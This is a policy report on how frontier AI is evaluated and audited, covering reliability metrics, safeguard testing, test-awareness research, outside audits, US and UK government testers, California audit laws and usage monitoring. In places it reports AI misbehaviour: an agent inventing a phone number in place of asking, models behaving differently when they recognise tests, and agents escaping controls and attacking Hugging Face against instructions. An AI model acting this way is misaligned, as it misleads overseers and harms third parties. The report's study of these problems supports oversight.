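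The Princeton researchers who asked NIST to make reliability a separate goal have since extended their work in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They repeated each task, reworded the instructions, simulated faults in the tools, and asked the agents how confident they were. Reliability improved moderately on a set of customer service tasks and barely on a more open-ended set. The agents usually coped well with technical faults, but many were sensitive to rewording that left the meaning unchanged. The newest models broke fewer rules and judged their own confidence better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

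McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models were more reliable on five of six benchmarks, which seems to contradict this, but the two papers define reliability differently. McFadyen and colleagues measured how often a model solved a task that it had already solved at least twice. Rabanser and colleagues measured whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, using (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A new model that occasionally solves a hard task that earlier models always failed is therefore less consistent on this measure, even though it is more capable. Both findings can be right, so a standard that requires "reliability" has to specify which definition applies.

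Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, so other agents may have different weaknesses. They suggest that the required reliability should depend on how independently an agent works. An agent that fails one time in ten may still be useful if a programmer reviews every change, but it might be unacceptable if it issues refunds on its own.

### Open-world evaluations

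Even a good simulation leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving agents a few long tasks in the real world and studying closely what happens. People may help an agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a check that the user is human, but they must record each time they help.

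In their first trial, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The trial cost about $1,000. Only $25 of this went on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision.

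The logs also showed a problem that would not have been visible from a pass result alone. When the agent reached the phone number field on Apple's form, it made up a number instead of asking for one. The researchers had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number.

One success in one attempt gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the success rate, so this trial can't show how often an agent would succeed or whether another model would do better. It does show that an agent can complete the task, which was enough for the researchers to warn Apple about a possible wave of apps submitted by agents. In setting a standard, open-world evaluations are more useful for discovering what to test than for deciding which systems pass. Websites and company policies change, so nobody can repeat the trial under the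 same conditions a year later.

### Testing the safeguards

A model that can break into a network may still refuse to do so when asked. Testers need to measure separately how hard it is to get past that refusal, or past a filter that blocks the answer. They leave safeguards on for this test, although safeguards interfere with tests of capability. The AI Security Institute treated safeguards as a separate area of testing from its first year.

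A standard needs both results. A weak safeguard matters little if the model has no dangerous capabilities, but if the model could help with a serious attack, the safeguard may be the main protection against misuse.

A useful report on a safeguard test includes how many hours the testers needed, how skilled they were and what access they had. It should also describe how severe the bypass was, because one that produces a single vague answer is much less serious than one that makes the model help with almost anything. Finally, it should state whether the developer's fix held when the testers came back. Repeating the original attack isn't enough to show this, because a developer can block that exact attack and leave a close variation open.

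Without this information, "no bypass found" means very little. If skilled testers find a serious bypass in a model at random times, on average once per 100 hours of work, a 10-hour test would find nothing about 90% of the time and a 200-hour test about 14% of the time. A standard that requires "no bypass found" would therefore reward developers for keeping tests short. When the AI Security Institute described its methods in 2024, experts usually tried each scenario only once. By the calculation for clean records, one clean attempt rules out only failure rates above 95%.

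A better clause would set a minimum number of hours and the skills testers must have, and require them to report how long the first serious bypass took. One team's result would still be a poor estimate, since if it finds a bypass after 50 hours, the true average could be from about 14 hours to about 2,000. Several teams working separately would narrow this range. The developer would also have to repeat the test after a major update, since a change to the model or the filter can reopen an old gap.

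### When the model recognises the test

All these trials assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use, but models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the test record as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than the same company's older models.

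Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores don't show how often a model considers this unprompted or acts on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) found such reasoning had little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between recognising a test and behaving differently in it, although it studied the change in behaviour closely in just one model.

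This uncertainty weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. An agent that takes over the simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the simulation, but one that fails may have held back. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was in a test, partly because getting the app published would demonstrate the ability either way. In tests of conduct, such as whether an agent obeys its operator, good behaviour is weak evidence if the model knew it was being watched. Bad behaviour is stronger evidence but not conclusive, since a model may break a rule in a simulation precisely because its actions have no consequences there.

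Checking a model's written reasoning won't always reveal that it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished internally between test prompts and ordinary ones. One outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test. A standard should allow evaluators to withhold a verdict, and shouldn't count that as a pass.

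One remedy is to make tests more like real use. Li and colleagues' method shows which benchmarks are easiest to recognise, so evaluators can replace those first. Another is to alter the internal signals linked to recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Hua and colleagues (2025) did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, and it then behaved in tests as it did with real users. It is less clear how well this works on models without such training, and outside testers can try it only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

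## Independent checks: who tests, and with what access

Outside testers need the developer's permission to examine a model's internals. The developer usually also decides how long they have, which version of the model they test and whether they may publish what they find. Depending on what the developer allowed, a finding of "no serious problems" can be much stronger evidence from one outside check than from another.

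Most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Developers that grant more access usually do so through individual contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms.

### What an outsider adds

A developer's own testers know the model best and can examine nearly everything about it. But they work for a company that loses money when a release is late, and they tend to share its assumptions about what could go wrong. Outsiders are more likely to question those assumptions.

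*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the biology trial, sees three jobs for outside assessors. They can confirm that the developer's tests were sound, check its claims with their own methods, or supply skills and staff that it lacks. If the developer's cyber test left out a type of attack, an assessor who designs a new test is more likely to notice than one who only reviews the existing test and confirms its score.

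The Forum takes the cautious position that outside assessments complement a developer's internal work rather than replace it. Brundage and colleagues also want developers to keep testing, but they would let auditors choose their own measures and examine the company as well as the model.

How much an outside check is worth depends on six conditions:

- **Independence:** the testers lose nothing by reporting bad news.
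- **Competence:** they know enough to bring out a model's best performance and to recognise a bad test.
- **Access:** they can see what the claim is about, which may be a training record rather than the model.
- **Time:** they can fix a broken test and run it again. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues noted.
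- **Freedom to publish:** the developer may correct errors and remove secrets, but can't suppress the conclusion.
- **A criterion:** there is a written requirement or claim to check against. Without one, the testers can describe what they saw but can't say whether the developer passed.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit's conclusion depends on unverified assumptions. The last column of the table gives invented examples.

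| Level | What the auditor examines | What the conclusion depends on | A claim it might support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Largely information from the company | "This version resisted our attacks for three weeks" |
| AAL-2 | The system and risks across the company | More non-public evidence, fewer company statements | "The company ran every test its framework requires" |
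| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Still fewer unchecked assumptions | "No model in internal use lacked the promised safeguards" |
| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously | Checks that work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor | "The company is not hiding a more dangerous model" |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

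The higher levels cover the whole company because a model can cause harm without being released, and an auditor who examined only the finished product would miss that risk. Thieves might copy the model, or agents might escape their controls during training or testing, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

AAL-4 is difficult because a company can hand over genuine records and withhold others. Auditors would need evidence that is hard to fake, and the use of computing power is one candidate. If a company owns 100,000 chips and its records show what 80,000 of them were doing last month, the auditor can ask about the other 20,000. This works only if the auditor can count the chips independently, including any the company rents elsewhere.

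An audit can also go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and let the finding lapse when one of them no longer holds. They propose another review after a new release or a serious incident, and periodic, thorough reviews of things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

### Access levels and their security risks

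Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for the EU code, which cover only what testers need to look for dangerous capabilities in a model. They match AL1 (questions and answers only) to the code's term "best practice" and consider it suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model. They match AL2 to "state of the art". It gives testers some internal signals and substantial information, and suits a model with a significant jump in capability. AL3 (full access) suits a step change in capability, or a case where the release decision depends on the result.

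A small example shows the benefit of AL2. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time. Testers who can only read its answers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. If the developer also shows them the model's probability for each possible next word, they could see the dangerous answer's 1% probability in a single attempt.

The same probabilities can help an outsider work out the model's size and design, which developers treat as trade secrets. Testers who work for several companies might also accidentally pass knowledge from one to another. A dishonest tester could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

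Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, sorted such dangers into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login details
- access that remains open after it should have ended

They then rated how severe each risk is for six types of access, ranging from asking the model questions to seeing its training data or using the developer's computers. Letting testers only ask questions exposes much less than giving them a copy of the model, so a developer that refuses access for "security" reasons should have to say which risk it means and for which type of access.

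The ratings came from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so they reflect informed judgement rather than a count of leaks. Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give, supported the project. Even so, the paper proposes controls on evaluators' access rather than keeping them out, such as giving testers only the access their task requires and ending it on a fixed date. It assigns responsibility for each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

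Charnock and colleagues also think that developers can probably manage the security risks. Testers could run certain internal analyses through a controlled interface without holding a copy of the model, or read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Some newer technical methods are still too slow or cumbersome for large models. The security objection is therefore strongest against handing over a complete model and weak against showing an auditor documents such as safety meeting minutes.

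### What a two-week test can support

Suppose a developer makes six claims about a new model and gives an outside team ten business days to test it through a programming interface (API), which lets the team's software send requests and read the answers. That is half the 20 business days the EU code treats as appropriate for most risks.

| The developer's claim | What the API test can show | What else the team needs |
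|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to write malicious software | A fair estimate for the kinds of request tested | Proof that the public gets the same version |
| The model can't take over a company network | That the claim is false, if the model succeeds; much less if it fails | A version without safeguards, a large token budget and perhaps permission to train it further |
| The benchmark questions were not in the training data | Hints, such as a much lower score on reworded questions | Training records |
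| The developer reported all its test results | Almost nothing | Logs of every run, including abandoned ones |
| Staff use the model only with safeguards on | Nothing | Internal usage logs and interviews |
| Nobody has stolen the model | Nothing | Security logs and an inspection of the systems |

The API test can help check claims about the model's behaviour, but it is almost no help in checking claims about what the company did. More time would improve the network test, but even a year of API testing wouldn't show whether the developer left out an embarrassing result.

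Because the developer keeps the logs, the outside team should choose which weeks or test runs to inspect, and compare the logs with records the developer didn't prepare for the audit, such as bills for computing power. For the first claim, the developer could record a digital fingerprint of the model the team tested. An auditor with access to the developer's servers could later check whether the public is using the same model. The team would have to check the filters around the model separately, because changing a filter doesn't change the model's fingerprint.

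### Government testers

In May 2026, CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, a level of secrecy that few private evaluators could offer developers.

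The centre's weakness is its lack of authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that the law doesn't require developers or other parts of the government to listen to its staff. The centre had apparently tested the technology days before the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

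UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. It assessed 30 models in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues, but this can't be compared with the American figure, which counts evaluations rather than models. Transformer considered UK AISI more influential than CAISI, partly because it works closely with other agencies and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. In the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and mentioned none that CAISI had found. CAISI may have contributed more than this suggests, since it does some of its work in secret.

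The British centre has far more money than the American one. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer put it at about $15 million because it included half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It also reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

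Congress has considered giving CAISSI more money. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise its budget to $20 million and write its role into law, and a broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Neither had passed when Transformer described them.

### Who CAISSI answers to

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer reported that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then also became the centre's acting director.

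In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that the halt would last while the administration implemented a new executive order. The White House had also told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements. Testing continued, but outsiders could no longer read the results. OpenAI had told officials that the centre was important and should keep its power, which suggests that at least one company it tests prefers it to an unknown replacement.

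Later in the year, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to AP. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political officials could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that treating model safety as a matter of national security encourages secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the testing.

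Others told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since it had little influence inside the Commerce Department. British experience also suggests that a tester can be close to the head of government and remain useful. UK AISI has kept publishing detailed results since it moved to the Cabinet Office, including some that make models look dangerous. But most of the companies it tests are American, so a British government has less reason to protect them.

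The centre's freedom to publish is probably a better sign of its independence than its place in the government. If officials let it report its methods and main findings on a fixed schedule, leaving out only details that would help an attacker, a suppressed result would at least leave a visible gap. At present, when no report appears, the public can't tell whether the centre found nothing, found something alarming or didn't test the model.

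### Contractors, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Developers also hire or invite private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity. These firms can often start faster than a government body and may have rarer skills. But the developer decides whether to invite them back. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

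In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). An embedded evaluator could see problems that a two-week test would miss, such as a team skipping a safety check to meet a deadline.

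American bank supervisors have long placed examiners inside the largest banks. These examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records, and the bank can't dismiss them. AI companies, by contrast, can limit evaluators' access and stop using them, AP reported. Without a written guarantee of access, an embedded evaluator may learn a great deal in normal times but nothing during a crisis. Evaluators who share an office with developers for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

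Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord. The one-page text commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", which include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and board reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The standards are voluntary, though President Trump called them "morally binding", and AP reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

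The accord's criterion is also weak. Hindustan Times reported that the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That covers the main worry at the time, an agent that breaks into another company's computers against its instructions, but it would not obviously cover a model that works as intended and gives a criminal useful advice.

The administration may yet add a stronger check. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported that in October Scott Kupor, vice chair of the new Super Intelligence Force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials can still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. A board can order changes that an outside auditor can't, but it also answers to shareholders, so it might not share a report that only it receives.

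### What the state laws require

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by 1 January 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the text on CalMatters (*SB 813*, 2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance over a misleading report or poor cybersecurity.

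The developer can pay its own auditor, at reasonable market rates. The payment can't depend on the result.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to have an audit, but a developer that passes one can use it as evidence if somebody sues over harm its model caused. An audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The developer can argue that the audit shows it was careful, and the injured person can reply that the audit was shallow or out of date.

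Earlier drafts offered developers much more legal protection. In one, certification would have been a defence to claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Such protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek an audit and an equally strong reason to look for a lenient auditor, but both incentives are weaker under the final law.

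Legislators also changed what counts as an audit. Under one draft, an audit would assess whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. Under the enacted definition, it covers the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could check, for instance, whether a developer has a procedure for following its safety framework under SB 53, but passing would not necessarily mean the model is safe.

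The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bans unregistered people from selling or conducting these audits from that date. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must pay an annual fee, avoid financial ties that would impair their independence, and not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the state's attorney general.

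An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company later may therefore still have a reason to be lenient.

Illinois, by contrast, requires annual audits from 2028 under SB 315. California's system for approving auditors could become useful there, because requiring audits creates demand for auditors whether or not good ones exist. But Illinois's requirement begins a year before California must have its full register running, which shows how difficult it is to have approved auditors in place before audits become compulsory.

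At the federal level, the draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Transformer reported that CAISSI would license and oversee the auditors, which would give it some of the authority it now lacks.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Auditors still face financial pressure when payment for a favourable result is banned. A firm that gets half its income from one developer knows it could lose that income in future years if it writes a critical report, even if this year's fee is fixed.

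The developer's freedom to choose among auditors and reports also matters. Suppose five auditors are honest, but each has an independent 20% chance of missing a serious fault. A developer that hires one at random has a 20% chance of passing despite the fault. If it can consult them in turn and publish only the first favourable report, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Requiring developers to register each audit before it starts and disclose the outcome would remove most of this advantage.

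Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that prevent this kind of shopping, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is to charge all large developers a fee and have a public body choose the auditor for each. Auditors would then depend less on any one client, although the public body could come under the kind of political pressure critics fear at CAISI.

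Refusing all help from developers would be expensive. METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. If models in that family tend to miss the same things, the investigation might have missed them too. METR still reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, so the free credits evidently didn't keep it from publishing unflattering findings. But a small non-profit would struggle to pay that much itself, and a developer could decline to offer the credits next time.

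### Scarce experts and false assurance

Many of the people who can test frontier models well work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. Strict independence rules therefore shrink the already small pool of qualified testers. Burns's removal from CAISI shows how having worked for a developer can become a political problem even when that experience is also a qualification.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms without all the necessary skills could subcontract or form consortia. An accounting firm could check whether executives followed the release procedure while a specialist laboratory tested the model's knowledge of biology. AB 1405 exempts accountants from some of its rules under certain conditions, which makes it easier for them to take part. They have long experience of checking whether a company's controls work, which is what California's definition of an audit covers.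 But accountants can't be expected to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and few standards yet define an acceptable result.

It takes years to train enough experts, and developers won't pay for many audits until someone requires them. This is a reason to start with the small number of companies at the frontier, and with AAL-1 audits, which firms can already carry out. Delaying audits until the profession matures would probably make it mature much more slowly, because auditors learn partly by doing audits.

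Even a competent audit can do harm if people read too much into it. A company might advertise a model as "independently audited" after a three-week test of one version, and a hospital might then skip its own checks, which could leave patients worse off than if there had been no audit.

The assurance levels are meant to prevent this misunderstanding, but they help only if buyers know what the numbers mean. California requires the agency to state on its website that publishing its criteria does not endorse any AI system, but a hospital manager is more likely to read the company's advertisement than the agency's website. A standard could require any company that mentions an audit in its publicity to give the assurance level, the version tested and the date the finding expires, in the same place and type size.

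## Usage data from deployed systems

Before release, testers and auditors have to guess what people will ask a model to do. After release, the developer can see from its records who uses the system, what for, how often, and how this changes from month to month. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It knew that its tests couldn't cover every risk, so it analysed a large sample of conversations in which Claude had operated a computer, and used the results to tighten its safety measures. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system that made this analysis possible.

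### From private chats to public totals

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers, and they send far more messages than any team could read. Clio has AI models do most of the reading instead:

1. **Sample.** Software draws a random sample of conversations. Anthropic's published results came from people with free and Pro accounts, not from business customers.
2. **Summarise.** A model notes what each conversation is about, under instructions to leave out personal details. A request from a named nurse in Leeds about a parking fine becomes "help with appealing a parking fine".
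3. **Group.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and then sorts them into groups around shared centres.
4. **Suppress.** Software discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, because a group of three people might identify them.
5. **Label and check.** A model writes a title and description for each remaining group. A further check by a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
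6. **Publish.** Software arranges the groups into broader categories, and the developer publishes the totals.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a large developer can hardly claim that it can't afford one.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's sorting on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with about 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which shift between topics and contain sarcasm and slang. In a privacy check on 5,000 real conversations, no published group contained private information. But this result doesn't mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries.

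OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), instead sorted messages into categories chosen in advance. According to Grounding Page's *How People Are Using ChatGPT*, software first filtered out private details, and five classifiers then labelled each message. The labels included the topic, the user's intent and whether the message was about work. The researchers tested the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, according to the research catalogue Empirical Economics of AI.

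Fixed categories make it easy to compare one year with the next, but a use that nobody expected ends up under "other". Clio's groups can reveal such a use, although the groups may change from run to run. A regulator would therefore want both fixed categories and open grouping.

### What people do with chatbots

Chatterji and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming was a small share. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in 2024 to 73% in 2025, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI said the sample contained 1.5 million conversations.

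In a sample of one million Claude conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that developing web and mobile applications was the largest category, at over 10%. Neither Anthropic's figures nor OpenAI's represent AI use in general. Readers who saw only Anthropic's would overestimate how much people use chatbots for programming, and they might underestimate it if they saw only OpenAI's.

Anthropic (2026) has changed its methods for the Economic Index, its regular series on how people use Claude. Earlier editions each relied on one week of data, but the June 2026 edition samples conversations continuously. It also sorts them into more than 30 categories by what Claude produced. The most common outputs in the chat and office products were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from around 35% of these conversations on weekdays to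 just under 50% at weekends.

The change that matters most for safety rules is probably how much people delegate. In the chat and office products, a typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the typical session that produced one had a single human prompt. As people delegate more, a safety rule that relies on them to notice mistakes will protect them less, and benchmark scores wouldn't show this change.

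### One billion messages, 1,000 of them harmful

Usage data measures common behaviour well but rare behaviour poorly, and most of the misuse that frontier safety standards are meant to prevent is rare.

ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by July 2025. Suppose a detector screens one billion messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it catches 99% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will produce 990 true flags and about one million false ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 will be correct.

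The table shows what happens to the number of flags when something changes.

| Situation | True flags | False flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 990 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| The number of harmful messages doubles | 1,980 | 1,000,000 | 1,002,000 |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.12% instead of 0.1% | 990 | 1,200,000 | 1,201,000 |
| A new detector catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.01% | 800 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

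The total rises by 0.1% when the harm doubles and by 20% when the detector gets slightly worse. In the last row, the developer reports 90% fewer flags but misses 200 harmful messages instead of 10. A rule limiting the number of flagged messages would push developers towards that result. A rule that treated a high count as a sign of vigilance would be no better, because a developer could raise its count by flagging more harmless messages.

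Real detectors make errors that a developer might not predict. Anthropic's detectors wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and statistics about monsters in Dungeons & Dragons, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Tamkin and colleagues found these errors by comparing how often the detectors flagged each group of conversations with how concerning a Claude model judged the group to be. The two measures correlated fairly well (0.71). But the researchers treated the model's judgement as correct, so the comparison would not reveal a kind of harm that both the detectors and the model missed.

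A second detector would help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 980 true and 1,000 false flags would remain, few enough for people to read them all. But two detectors trained on similar examples are likely to make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging text about Dungeons & Dragons monsters, so more false flags would remain.

People can also review a random sample of the flags. If they read 10,000 of the original million and find 10 real cases, the full set probably contains between about 480 and 1,840. That range is wide, but unlike the raw count, it is an estimate of harm. It still leaves out the messages that the detector missed, and finding 10 missed messages among nearly a billion by random sampling is hopeless.

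The published totals are even less suited to detecting rare harm. A random sample of one million of these messages would contain one harmful message on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. If the developer also left out groups of fewer than 50 messages, a group of similar harmful messages would be unlikely to appear unless the billion contained around 50,000 of them.

For this reason, Anthropic's safety team runs Clio without the minimum group sizes, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation, which Anthropic shut down. Clio works well for finding repeated abuse like this, but Tamkin and colleagues concede that it can't find a single case of extreme misuse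 or prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

### Public surveys, and what a change of wording does

A developer's usage data covers only its own users. Public surveys can also reach people who use a competitor's model or no AI at all, but the results depend heavily on the questions asked.

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys businesses on topics including AI. Late in 2025, each survey received about 20,000 responses, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. The bureau then broadened the question to "any of its business functions". *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reported that the measured adoption rate jumped from about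 10% to 17%. The jump reflected the broader question rather than a sudden surge in AI adoption.

The Census Bureau's new, broader question may still miss some AI use. A European Union survey lists eight specific technologies and asks about any business purpose, and it found that only about 21% of firms that use AI use it in production. Economists at the St. Louis Fed used the European pattern to project that 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025, twice the share the Census Bureau measured months later. Listing technologies may remind managers of software they don't think of as AI.

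The American figure rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). Because the question's wording didn't change in that period, this rise is much better evidence of growth than the jump in 2025. But the bureau changed the question again on 19 October, as Willison (2026) noted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Following the president's order on terminology, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. It also replaced the examples, which now include marketing, pricing and customer service. If the figure jumps, analysts won't know whether the cause is the new name, which may confuse some managers, or the new examples, which may prompt others to answer yes.

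Estimates depend on the unit counted as much as on the wording. An economy might have nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use it, but 91% of employees work for a firm that does. The table compares estimates from around the end of 2025. The second estimate comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, and the others come from Allen.

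| Source | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI in their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses AI, according to senior managers | 78% |

The second and fourth rows appear to measure the same thing, yet one is more than twice the other. Allen suggests the managers may know more about their firms' use of AI, or may feel pressure to report some use. A law that took effect "once half of American business uses AI" would already have been in force by the last measure, but far from taking effect by the first.

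### Activity and outcome

More AI use doesn't necessarily mean more results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases, and some may have been awaiting review or not worth releasing.

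The results also depend on when usage is measured. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain faded. Their code also became more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic quality checks, and these effects lasted. A developer that counted only lines of code in the first month would have seen the gain but missed its decline and the lasting quality problems.

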